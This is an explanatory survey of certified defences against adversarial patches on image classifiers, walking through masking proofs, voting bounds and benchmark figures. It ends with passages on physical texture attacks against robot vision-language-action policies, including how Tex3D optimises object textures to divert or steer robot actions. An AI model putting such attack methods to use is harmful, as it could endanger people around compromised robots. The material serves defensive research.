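In a task with many steps, an adaptive attacker may also react to what has happened so far, an ability separate from knowledge of the defence. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) also distinguishes attackers by how much of a robot's run they see before designing the patch. Earlier work assumed access to the whole run, while this paper allows only the first few frames. Its attack still places the patch using the model's attention maps, which show which parts of the image influence the model most, so an attacker can know a great deal about the model despite seeing very little of the run.

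For a single image, none of these differences matters, because every attack still produces a member of A(x). Over several steps, the robot's response to one attacked image affects what its camera sees next, so the attacker can influence the next image x and the set A(x) that the next proof has to cover. A certificate for the first image does not cover later ones, so Lu and colleagues repeat their check each time the robot's model chooses new actions. Their guarantee allows the patch to move between checks.

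## How does masking turn the size limit into a proof?

If a defender blanks out a square that contains the whole patch, the result is identical to the clean photograph with the same square blanked out, so the attacker cannot influence the prediction. Because the defender doesn't know where the patch is, masking defences try many positions and compare the predictions. The size limit P ensures that a modest number of positions is enough for at least one mask to cover the patch, wherever it is.

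### Covering masks

In a covering mask set, every allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one mask. Xiang and colleagues build such a set for PatchCleanser by sliding a square mask across the image in regular steps. Along one axis, let the mask be M pixels wide and let each step, called the stride, be s pixels. The masks start at columns 0, s, 2s and so on, and a last mask sits flush against the right edge. Every patch of width P fits inside some mask if

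P ≤ M − s + 1.

To see why, take a patch that extends past the right edge of the first mask. The mask ends at column M − 1, so the patch must start at column M − P + 1 or later. By the condition, M − P + 1 is at least s, the column where the second mask starts. A patch that extends past the right edge of one mask therefore starts no earlier than the next mask, and the last mask reaches the right edge of the image, so it covers any patch that the earlier masks don't. In two dimensions, the same condition applies to rows and columns separately, and the mask set contains every combination of a row position and a column position.

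In practice, the defender starts from P and from the number of masks they can afford. For a 224-pixel image, a 38-pixel patch and eight masks per axis, the formulas give

s = ⌈(224 − 38 + 1) / 8⌉ = 24,

M = P + s − 1 = 38 + 24 − 1 = 61,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The masks start at columns 0, 24, 48, 72, 96, 120, 144 and 163, and at the same rows. These 8 × 8 = 64 masks take care of all 34,969 positions of the patch. A patch that starts at column 23 ends at column 60, just inside the first mask, and a patch that starts at column 24 begins exactly where the second mask does.

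### Why one round of masking cannot recover the label

Suppose a defender has only four masks, and an attacker has put a patch on a photograph of a volcano so that the network answers "tiger cat". Mask 2 hides the patch. The predictions under the four masks might be

tiger cat, volcano, tiger cat, tiger cat.

The most frequent label is the attacker's, because the patch stays visible under most of the masks. Choosing the least frequent label is no safer, because the same four predictions could come from a photograph of a tiger cat in which the attacker placed a patch under mask 1 and designed it to produce "volcano" whenever mask 2 is in place. A rule that uses only these four labels must give the same answer for both photographs, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

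PatchCleanser tells the two cases apart by adding a second mask. For the volcano photograph, the predictions for each pair of masks could look like this:

| First mask | with mask 1 | with mask 2 | with mask 3 | with mask 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | tiger cat | volcano | tiger cat | tiger cat |
| Mask 2 | volcano | volcano | volcano | volcano |
| Mask 3 | tiger cat | volcano | tiger cat | tiger cat |
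| Mask 4 | tiger cat | volcano | tiger cat | tiger cat |

Entries on the diagonal apply the same mask twice, so they repeat the one-mask predictions. The attacker can influence every entry except those in the row and column of mask 2. "Volcano" fills the row of mask 2, but "tiger cat" never fills a row, because every row crosses the column of mask 2, where the prediction is "volcano". In the other photograph, where the patch is under mask 1, "volcano" would not fill the row of mask 2, because the entry in the column of mask 1 would be "tiger cat".

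The full procedure, which Xiang and colleagues call double-masking, has three steps:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the prediction. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most frequent label. Take each mask that gave a different label and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If all these two-mask predictions repeat the first mask's label, return that label.
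3. If no mask passes this test, return the most frequent label from the first step.

The test needs outputs that can be exactly equal, which labels can be but continuous robot actions rarely are.

### The theorem and its proof

Let f be the undefended network and D the defended one. Write each mask m as a grid with 0 inside the blanked square and 1 elsewhere, so that x ⊙ m is the masked image. The theorem has two conditions. The mask set covers every allowed patch, and every two-mask prediction on the clean image x is correct:

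f(x ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for all masks m and m′ in the set.

This includes the case m = m′, so every one-mask prediction is also correct. Therefore, D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

For the proof, take any attacked image x′ in A(x). Some mask in the set, call it h, hides the whole patch. Since x′ and x differ only inside the patch, x′ ⊙ h = x ⊙ h. Any prediction that uses h is therefore the same as on the clean image, and correct:

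f(x′ ⊙ h ⊙ m) = f(x ⊙ h ⊙ m) = y for every mask m.

If all the one-mask predictions on x′ agree, they are all y, because masking with h alone gives y. D then returns y in the first step.

Suppose the one-mask predictions disagree and the most frequent label is the correct one, y. D then tests each mask m that gave a wrong label z. When D adds h to m, the prediction is y, so the two-mask predictions for m are not all z and m fails the test. Every tested mask fails this way, so D reaches the third step and returns the most frequent label, y.

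Now suppose the most frequent label is wrong. The mask h gave y, so D tests it. Any mask that gave a wrong label fails, because adding h changes the prediction to y. The mask h passes, because every two-mask prediction that includes it is y. D therefore returns y in the second step, either at h or at an earlier mask that also gave y and passed. If two labels tie for most frequent, D may pick either, because the proof covers both cases.

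Double-masking only runs f and compares the labels it outputs, so the argument holds for any classifier. By contrast, the interval method of Chiang and colleagues has to follow the possible pixel values through every layer of the network, and Xiang and colleagues list it as computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

### A patch that no mask covers

All three cases of the proof require a mask h that hides the whole patch. Without one, the equation x′ ⊙ h = x ⊙ h is not guaranteed to hold for any mask, and the attacker may be able to make all the one-mask predictions agree on a wrong label, which D would return in the first step.

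In the 64-mask example, one extra pixel of patch width is enough to break the proof. A 39-pixel patch that starts at column 23 begins one column before the second mask and ends at column 61, one column beyond the first. The same gap recurs at columns 47, 71, 95, 119 and 143, and at the corresponding rows. Of the 34,596 positions that a 39-pixel patch can take, 2,196 escape every mask. The strip left visible may be only one pixel wide, which is probably too little to fool most networks, but the proof no longer rules out a successful attack. The procedure still returns a label as usual, with no sign of the problem. DorPatch deliberately exploits this weakness by scattering its pixels so that no single mask hides them all.

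### Counting the model calls

To certify an image, the defender has to run the network on the image with every pair of masks applied. The order of the two masks doesn't matter, so K masks give K(K + 1)/2 predictions, counting each mask paired with itself. The following figures are for a 38-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image.

| Masks per axis | Stride | Mask side | Masks in total | Share of the image under one mask | Model calls to certify |
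|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 131 | 4 | 34.2% | 10 |
| 4 | 47 | 84 | 16 | 14.1% | 136 |
| 6 | 32 | 69 | 36 | 9.5% | 666 |
| 8 | 24 | 61 | 64 | 7.4% | 2,080 |
| 187 | 1 | 38 | 34,969 | 2.9% | about 611 million |

Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask has to be larger and so hides more of what the network needs to classify the image. Xiang and colleagues measured this trade-off on 5,000 ImageNet images with a 2% patch. With 36 masks, certified accuracy was 62.2% and one image took 672 milliseconds, about 40 times as long as without the defence. With four masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds and certified accuracy to 44.3%. Adding masks improved certified accuracy a lot at first, then less and less.

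Classifying an image in deployment usually takes fewer model calls than certifying one. If all 64 one-mask predictions agree, as they do on most clean images, D stops after those 64 calls. If they disagree, it makes more calls, up to 2,080 in total.

Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant, challenger masking, that needs at most 127 calls for 64 masks. It takes two masks that gave different labels, applies both at once, and uses the new prediction to discard at least one of them. The mask that hides the patch is never discarded, so the variant certifies exactly the same images. Its clean accuracy is slightly lower because it can return a wrong label after only a few of these comparisons, whereas double-masking returns a wrong label only if the prediction stays the same under every second mask.

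### How well the network tolerates masks

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is the share of test images on which every two-mask prediction is right. In 2021, it reached 62.1% on ImageNet with a 2% patch. The best earlier defence, PatchGuard, had certified 26.0% with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 83.9%, within a point of the undefended network's 84.8%.

The certificate can fail on an image that no allowed patch would break, since two masks side by side can hide a small object that one patch cannot. Xiang and colleagues certified more images when the main object was large. Their results also varied widely by class, with certificates for every hamster test image but only 4% of "screen" images. Of 1,000 ImageNet images tested, 63.6% had certificates, while 69.9% stayed correct under the stronger of two attacks. The attacks targeted the undefended network, so the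 true robust accuracy may lie anywhere between the two figures.

Training can make a network more tolerant of masks. Xiang and colleagues blanked out two random squares in each training image, a technique called Cutout. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, this raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, from 39.4% to 78.8%. On photographs of house numbers, it raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Without Cutout, the network fails under at least one pair of masks on almost every house-number image, because a digit is easy to hide.

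Traffic signs have the same difficulty. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, a normally trained network had an error rate of about 3% with a single mask at the edge of the image, but 50% to 59% with any one of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate, since 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits. Training on images with two masks from the defence's own set, with the first chosen from the central area more often than chance, raised certified accuracy by more than 50 points. It lowered clean accuracy under the defence by 0.6 points for one network and 2.4 for the other.

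The guarantee stays valid after such training because the theorem holds for any network. But the retrained network has to recognise signs from whatever remains visible around the masks. The experiment used only one German dataset, and those visual cues may be less reliable with other cameras or in other countries.

### Detection with one mask

A defender who only wants to detect attacks can stop after the first round. Minority Reports does this, and its certificate only requires every one-mask prediction on the clean image to be correct. With 64 masks, the certificate takes 64 model calls instead of 2,080, and the network has to classify the image correctly with one mask applied instead of two.

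According to *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023), Minority Reports cannot scale to ImageNet because the training is difficult and the computation heavy. PatchCensor applies the idea to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small blocks and exchange information between them through attention. It stops the rest of the network from attending to the blocks in the masked region instead of blanking out pixels, which needs no extra training. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, it certifies 67.1% of images, with a clean accuracy of 81.8%.

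The clean accuracy equals that of the undefended network, but the defence can raise false alarms on clean images. An image counts as certified if the prediction is right and all the masked predictions agree with it. The gap between the clean accuracy of 81.8% and the certified accuracy of 67.1% therefore consists of images that the network classifies correctly but that fail the agreement test with no attacker present. If every failure triggers a warning, the user gets a false alarm on at least one clean image in seven.

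Under attack, a detection defence may return a warning instead of the correct label. Huang and colleagues consider a warning more sensible than an unreliable label, and give the example of a driver-assistance system that informs the driver of the risk when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Detection's gain in certified accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports with the same network and masks as PatchCleanser, on ImageNet with a 2% patch. At its most cautious setting, Minority Reports certified 74.3% of images, but more caution lowers its clean accuracy. When both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60% of images, and PatchCleanser's certificates guarantee the correct label.

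### CertMask and the case for a single round

*CertMask* (AAAI 2026) claims to recover the correct label in a single round. It places the masks more densely, so that every allowed patch lies inside k masks instead of one, which is called k-fold coverage. If all the predictions agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that one, on the reasoning that an attack changes every prediction except the k it cannot reach. Otherwise, it returns the most frequent label.

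The network runs once per mask, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas double-masking can grow with its square. But the number of masks is much larger. To cover an n × n image k = a × b times, *CertMask* needs

⌈a·n / (M − P)⌉ × ⌈b·n / (M − P)⌉ masks.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, it uses 48-pixel masks and k = 3 × 2. With a patch 32 pixels wide, this gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and every image needs one model call per mask. PatchCleanser with its usual 36 masks needs 36 calls per image when the predictions agree and at most 666 when they don't.

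With a vision transformer on ImageNet, *CertMask* reports 75.5% certified accuracy for a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The paper calls this 13.4-point difference its largest gain, but its results include a larger one, from 53.0% to 69.8% with a ResNet. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, the transformer's certified accuracy is 96.4% with CertMask and 89.1% with PatchCleanser.

These figures are probably not certified accuracies in the usual sense. *CertMask* proves that the masks cover every patch k times, but it doesn't prove that the voting rule then returns the correct label, and the rule as described does not guarantee it. If all 1,176 one-mask predictions for a photograph of a tiger cat are originally right, and a patch changes exactly six of them to "volcano", then "volcano" is the label that appears exactly k times, and the defence returns it. Perhaps no patch can do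 this to a particular network, but a certificate would have to rule it out, and coverage alone does not. The four-mask example above has the same ambiguity, which PatchCleanser needs its second round to resolve.

The figures may be high because the experiments count images on which all one-mask predictions are correct. That condition supports detection, and 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached on the same task. Counting this way would also explain why certified accuracy for a 3% patch falls from 78.6% at k = 1 to 74.0% at k = 6, since with more masks, more predictions must all be correct.

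Double-masking remains the stronger result for recovery because the voting rule has no proof. In 2025, *PatchDEMUX*, which extends certification to classifiers that return several labels, still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for single labels. Among the earlier vision transformer results that *CertMask* cites, the best is 64.9% certified accuracy for a 2% patch, with 82.4% clean accuracy, achieved with a refined form of Cutout training.

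### Inputs that may already carry a patch

All these certificates start from a clean, labelled image, but the images a deployed model receives have no labels and may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser's theorem implies that D returns the correct label on every patched version of a certified image, but the user can't determine from the theorem whether a given image is one of those versions.

One remedy is to run the certification on the input itself. The true label is unknown, so the check uses the network's own prediction in its place. For an input z, it asks whether

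f(z ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = f(z) for all masks m and m′.

If so, the theorem implies that D gives the same label to z and to every image that differs from z by one patch. If z is a patched version of a clean image x, then x is one of those images, because the two differ only inside one allowed square. D therefore gives x the same label, and the user would know that the attacker had not changed the label.

The trouble is that this check always fails when it matters most, as *MRCert* (October 2026) proves. Suppose x passes the check, and x′ is a patched version that fools the undefended network, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Some mask h hides the patch, and therefore

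f(x′ ⊙ h) = f(x ⊙ h) = f(x) ≠ f(x′).

x′ does not pass, because passing requires every masked prediction to equal f(x′) and the prediction under h differs. D still returns the right label for x′, but the user gets no certificate with it. Comparing the masked predictions with one another instead of with f(x′) would help a little. An image like x′ could then pass, but only if the patch stopped working under every mask, and attackers who know the defence optimise their patches to keep working under masks.

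### Certificates with up to four masks

*MRCert* avoids the problem by treating clean-looking and attacked-looking inputs differently. It first checks whether every two-mask prediction equals f(z). If so, it returns f(z), and it certifies this label if every three-mask prediction also equals f(z).

If the two-mask check fails, the input has probably been attacked. The defence then looks for a mask h whose prediction stays the same under any two additional masks, and returns the label predicted under h. It certifies the label if some mask's prediction also stays the same under any three additional masks, for four masks in total. If no single mask passes the test with two additional masks, the defence looks for a pair of masks that does, and returns that pair's label without a certificate.

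The fourth mask is needed because a certificate must hold for every image that is one patch away from the input. If the input already has a patch, some of those images have two. Let L be the label under h, and let w be an image that differs from z by one more patch. Some mask g hides the new patch, so w and z are identical under g. Any combination of up to four masks that includes both h and g therefore gives L on w. Each rule that could return a different label for w requires a prediction to stay the same under further masks, but those masks could be h and g, which would change the prediction to L. The pair of h and g always passes, so the defence returns L for w.

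By the same reasoning, if every four-mask prediction on a clean image is correct, every patched version of that image gets both the correct label and a certificate. The paper calls this round-trip certification. The ImageNet results below compare it with PATCHCURE, which uses two-mask certificates. The patched images come from one real attack on 500 photographs.

| | *MRCert*, 16 pixels | PATCHCURE, 16 pixels | *MRCert*, 32 pixels | PATCHCURE, 32 pixels |
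|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images: certified accuracy | 57.8% | 63.5% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
| Clean images: round-trip certified accuracy | 38.7% | impossible | 15.6% | impossible |
| Patched images: correct label | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Patched images that fool the undefended network: correct label and certificate | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |

With a 16-pixel patch, the undefended network still classified 14.6% of the attacked photographs correctly. The 35.1% is a share of the other 427, so about 150 attacked images received both the correct label and a certificate. The 35.1% was measured against one attack, and a different attack might lower it. The proven figure is the round-trip accuracy of 38.7%, the share of clean test images whose patched versions are all certain to receive a certificate. A 16-pixel square covers only 0.5% of the image, and at 32 pixels the proven share falls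 to 15.6%.

PATCHCURE does better in the rows that do not require a certificate for an attacked input. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the user does with a certificate. A vehicle that brakes whenever a sign has no certificate benefits from certificates for attacked signs, while a system that acts on every label, certified or not, would do better with PATCHCURE.

The computation required also limits how many masks the defence can use. A set of 64 masks has 2,080 combinations of one or two masks but 679,120 of up to four. *MRCert* reports 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That speed would not be possible with 679,120 combinations for each certified image.

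When a deployed system certifies an input, the label it gives is the one it would have given without any patch. That label may still be wrong, since the system misclassifies about 19% of clean ImageNet images. The guarantee also assumes that every input is either clean or has a single patch within the size limit. If someone puts two stickers on a sign, the input may differ from the clean image by two patches, and the certificate no longer guarantees that both get the same label.

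## How do voting and small receptive fields turn the size limit into a proof?

Masking works because at least one mask hides the whole patch. Another group of defences leaves the patch visible and limits how much of the decision it can affect. The defender makes many predictions, each from a small piece of the image, and returns the label with the most votes. A patch within the size limit can overlap at most a fixed number of pieces, so if the winning label is far enough ahead, no such patch can change the result.

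### Counting the votes a patch can change

Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing (2020) covers the image with overlapping vertical bands of width s. One band starts at each column, and any band that runs past the right edge wraps around to the left, so an image w pixels wide has w bands. For each band, a network receives the image with everything outside the band blanked out and votes for a label.

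Take a patch of width m whose left edge is in column i. A band overlaps it only if the band starts somewhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1. That is a range of

Δ = m + s − 1

starting columns. The other bands contain the same pixels as on the clean image, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case, the winner loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, which reduces the lead by 2Δ.

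On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image with s = 4 and m = 5, the patch can change 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes, so the winner needs a lead of about 16. Suppose 24 bands vote "ship" and 8 vote "truck". An attacker who turns eight "ship" votes into "truck" votes gets a tie at 16 each. Levine and Feizi break ties by returning whichever label comes first in the fixed list of classes. If "ship" comes first, a lead of 16 is enough. If "truck" comes first, "ship" needs a lead of 17. The full condition for a winning label c with n_c votes is that, for every other label c′,

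n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2(m + s − 1) + t,

where t is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list and 0 otherwise.

For each band, the network votes for every label whose score passes a threshold, which may be several labels or none. The proof still holds, because one band can change any single label's total by at most one. Allowing abstention raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on validation images from MNIST, where many bands are completely black and a forced vote is a guess. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.1%.

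Certification with vertical bands depends heavily on the shape of the patch. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high overlaps 27 of the 32 bands, so the winner would need a lead of 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 bands. The same patch turned upright overlaps only four. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that certified accuracy with vertical bands fell almost to zero for patches of 24 × 1 and 12 × 2 pixels. They see no reason why an attacker would choose a square patch, so they don't count column smoothing as a general patch defence.

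Square blocks avoid this problem. A square patch overlaps (m + s − 1)² of them, and a wide patch does no more damage than a tall one. But a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 blocks, and the network must run once on each. Certifying the 10,000 test images took 788 seconds with blocks and 28 seconds with bands.

### A more exact count

The 2Δ rule assumes that every vote the patch can reach originally went to the winner. Metzen and Yatsura check this for each patch position. They take all the votes that a patch there could change and give them to the strongest rival. The image is certified if the winner stays ahead at every position.

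Suppose "ship" leads "truck" by 23 votes to 9. That lead of 14 is too small for the 2Δ rule. If the nine "truck" votes are spread evenly across the image, every patch position overlaps at least two of them, so the attacker can take at most six votes from "ship", which still wins by at least 17 to 15. If the nine "truck" votes come from neighbouring bands, the attacker can place the patch away from them and take eight votes from "ship", which loses by 15 to 17.

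In Metzen and Yatsura's experiments, this check raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. The gain came entirely from a better proof, since the network and its predictions stayed the same.

### One network run instead of hundreds

Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, collects all its votes in a single run of the network by limiting the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given feature. In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before. If every layer combines 3 × 3 blocks, a feature in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels and one in the second on 5 × 5. In most deep networks, the last features depend on much of the image, so a small patch may change all of them. BagCert keeps the receptive field small by replacing most of the 3 × 3 blocks with single values.

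The number of features a patch can reach follows from the same reasoning as for the bands. If the patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start d pixels apart, the patch reaches at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / d⌉

features along each axis. Xiang and colleagues give this formula in *PATCHCURE* and credit its proof to PatchGuard, the 2020 defence that first discussed small receptive fields explicitly. BagCert's ImageNet network has 17-pixel receptive fields that start 4 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch therefore reaches at most 12 features per axis, or 144 of the 3,136 in the final grid.

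Limiting the number of corrupted features is not enough if the network averages their scores. Suppose 100 regions each give "volcano" a score of 10, and a patch reaches five of them. If the attacker can raise the "tiger cat" score to 1,000 in each of those five, "tiger cat" wins by 5,000 to 950 in total, although 95 regions still favour "volcano". Such large scores are possible even though pixel values cannot exceed 1, because the network's weights can amplify them.

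The defender therefore has to limit the scores too. Clipped BagNet, another defence from 2020, limits each score to a fixed range. BagCert turns each score into 0 or 1, so a region either votes for a label or doesn't.

PatchGuard instead masks some of the network's features. For each label, it looks for a group of neighbouring regions that a patch might have corrupted and drops their contribution. This can remove very large scores, but it also removes some genuine evidence. The mask has to be at least as large as the area the patch can corrupt, so PatchGuard's guarantees no longer hold if the patch is even slightly larger than assumed.

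BagCert's zero-or-one votes make training harder, because a small change in a score usually leaves the vote unchanged and gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. Metzen and Yatsura replace the step's gradient with that of a smooth curve, and train the network directly to increase the winner's lead. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, and took 43 seconds to check all 10,000 test images. The same network certified at least 40% of images against 24-pixel rectangles of any proportions.

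### Why interval bounds did not scale

The interval method of Chiang and colleagues leaves the receptive field unrestricted and calculates how far a patch could move each value in the network. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. If each input lies within e of a midpoint v, the outputs lie within |W|e of Wv + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

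These bounds are valid but often much too wide, because they ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose two features are both copies of the same pixel under the patch. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic uses only each feature's range, 0 to 1, so it allows any difference from −1 to 1. This extra width can build up from layer to layer.

Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow, which greatly lowered their accuracy on clean images. Their best CIFAR-10 network against 5 × 5 patches classified 47.8% of clean images correctly. They put the same architecture's accuracy at around 89%, presumably with ordinary training.

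The other obstacle was the number of patch positions, since each needs its own interval calculation. A 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image has 193² = 37,249 positions. Even on CIFAR-10, training the largest network with every position would have taken almost 15 days, and the researchers thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. On MNIST, though, it certified 60.4% of images against 5 × 5 patches, compared with 52.4% for derandomized smoothing.

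### Accuracy, robustness and speed

Derandomized smoothing performed poorly on ImageNet. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* later kept its voting rule but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. When most of the image is blank, a transformer can drop the blank tokens (blocks of the image), while a convolutional network has to process the blank pixels too.

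The paper separates the effect of the architecture from other improvements. With 19-pixel bands and a 2% patch, a ResNet-50 certified 18.3% of ImageNet images. The original derandomized smoothing had certified about 14%, and the paper attributes the ResNet's improvement to better selection of the trained model. A transformer of similar size certified 31.6%, and a larger one certified 38.3%. Widening the bands to 37 pixels raised the larger transformer's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% and left its certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%.

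Xiang and colleagues' *PATCHCURE* combines small receptive fields with masking. It splits a vision transformer into two parts. In the first part, tokens exchange information only within small groups, so a patch can corrupt only the groups it overlaps. The second part has no such restriction. The defence runs the first part once, then applies PatchCleanser's double-masking to the resulting features, repeating only the second part for each combination of masks.

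In one version, the groups are vertical strips two tokens, or 32 pixels, wide. A 32-pixel patch overlaps at most two of the seven strips and so corrupts at most 56 of the 196 features. The proof first shows that every allowed patch on the image changes features only inside an allowed region, and then that double-masking gives the correct label for every feature map changed in this way.

Splitting the network earlier improves accuracy but slows the defence, because more of the network has to run many times. If all 12 attention layers belong to the first part, the second part only averages the features and applies a simple classifier, so repeating it takes almost no compute. If the split comes before the first layer, the defence masks the image itself and becomes a form of PatchCleanser.

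The following figures come from Xiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, with one square patch covering 2% of the image. They all predate 2025, so they show how the trade-off changed rather than a current ranking.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Derandomized smoothing, 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
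| Clipped BagNet, 2020 | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| PatchGuard, 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| BagCert, 2021 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, 2021, most robust | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, 2021, fastest | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| PATCHCURE, 2023, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PATCHCURE, 2023, split after nine layers | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PATCHCURE, 2023, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

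Before PATCHCURE, the defences that ran at close to normal speed certified at most 26% of images. PATCHCURE's fastest version certified 44.2% and was about 1% slower than the undefended transformer. Its most robust version certified 17 percentage points more than the fastest but was almost 100 times slower.

The speeds are less certain than the accuracies. In this comparison, the most robust smoothed transformer is about 240 times slower than an undefended one. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* reports a slowdown of about 62 times for a model with the same clean and certified accuracy. The hardware and batch sizes differed, and perhaps the implementations did too.

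Of the PATCHCURE versions Xiang and colleagues tested, the fastest is also the most sensitive to larger patches, because a patch corrupts whole strips from top to bottom. Groups covering 32 × 32 pixels limit the damage from a 32-pixel patch to 16 of the 196 features. With all 12 layers in the first part, these groups gave 46.8% certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy to 71.3%.

### Keeping the right label among the top k

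Some systems show a list of likely answers, such as a shopping app that matches a photograph to products. A top-k certificate proves that the correct label stays among the first k answers under every allowed patch. PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet can produce these certificates, but *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* showed in 2025 that the method they use greatly overestimates what the attacker can do.

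The paper's example has 17 votes: nine for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch can change three votes, so in the worst case "panda" drops to six. The older method compares "panda" with one rival at a time. Either rival could rise to seven, so under this method "panda" might fall to third place. But this counts the attacker's three votes twice. With "panda" at six, each rival would need two more votes to draw level, four in total, so "panda" must stay in the top two.

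The paper's defence, CostCert, generalises this calculation. For each patch position, it keeps only the votes that the patch cannot reach. It then finds the smallest number of extra votes that would bring enough rivals level with the correct label to push that label out of the top k, counting every tie as a loss. If this number is larger than Δ for every position, the image has a top-k certificate. CostCert uses only the vote totals, so it does not have to try every way of distributing the attacker's votes. For k = 1, one rival drawing level is enough, and the calculation is essentially the same as Metzen and Yatsura's check.

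The double counting becomes severe with 1,000 labels and large patches. A 96-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image overlaps 114 of the 19-pixel bands and leaves 110. Even if all 110 remaining votes go to the correct label, the older method counts 114 votes for each of the 999 rivals, so it cannot rule out any of them overtaking the correct label. The attacker actually has only 114 votes in total, enough for one rival to catch up but not two, so the correct label stays in the top two. At this patch size, CostCert reports certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, while PatchGuard certifies nothing.

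A top-k certificate is weaker than the usual one because it guarantees only that the correct label stays among the top k predictions. An attacker may still be able to rank a wrong label above it.

### Limiting influence instead of removing it

The size limit guarantees that masking leaves some prediction free of the patch, but the PatchCleanser certificate requires the network to be right under every pair of masks. In voting, the size limit caps the number of predictions the attacker can change, and the rest only have to outnumber them. If a patch can change the votes of eight out of 32 bands, an image can still be certified when the network is wrong on eight bands of the clean image, provided the correct label wins ties. If the wrong votes are split evenly among three labels, the network can be wrong on 12.

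The drawback is that each vote uses much less of the picture. A 19-pixel band contains about 8% of an ImageNet photograph, while the predictions in masking use most of it. This difference is probably the main reason PatchCleanser certified 61.1% of images in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, while the best smoothed transformer certified only 38.2%.

A masking defence builds P, the assumed patch size, into its masks, so a larger P can require new masks and new predictions. Derandomized smoothing uses P only when counting the votes, so the defender can check a different patch size without changing the network or running it again. Each extra pixel of patch width lets the attacker change one more vote, which raises the required lead by two. An image with a vote of 26 to 6 is therefore certified against every square patch up to 6 pixels wide, or 7 if the winner also wins ties.

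## When does a texture on an object count as a bounded attack?

A sticker on a single photograph has a fixed size in pixels, so a defender can compare it directly with the limit P. A texture attack alters an object's surface, so the changed region moves with the object and grows in the image as the camera approaches. Whether a patch certificate covers the attack therefore depends on how large the object appears in each image.

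### From a flat patch to a painted object

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes patches from camouflage textures. A patch works only from certain viewpoints, while a camouflage texture wraps around the object, like the paint on a car or the pattern on a shirt, so part of it is visible from every side.

The difference matters for robot arms, which often have one camera overlooking the workspace and another on the wrist. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that flat patches often lose their effect on a moving wrist camera because perspective distorts them. Lee, Yoon and colleagues instead optimise the texture of a 3D object, starting with coarse patterns and adding finer ones later, so that the attack works both from far away and close up.

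A texture wrapped around an object may not work from every viewpoint. *ALLUDE* (2026), a test system for such attacks, includes a car texture that hid the car from a detector in all nine weather conditions tried. But neither this texture nor three published ones hid the car across views from a moving camera.

### How Tex3D makes and tests its textures

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, attack vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are models that turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. To optimise a texture, they need gradients from the robot's actions back to the colours of the object, and their simulator doesn't provide them. They therefore draw the object a second time in a renderer that does, with the same pose, camera and lighting, and paste it into the simulator's image:

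attacked image = m ⊙ painted object + (1 − m) ⊙ background.

The mask m is 1 wherever the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, so the texture covers the object's whole visible surface.

The optimisation searches for colours that move the robot's actions as far as possible from those it would take with the original object. It averages over many frames and viewpoints and gives more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly. In one example, the frame in which the robot grasps the object has a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.20 near the start and end of the task. A second version of the attack steers the robot towards actions the attacker has chosen.

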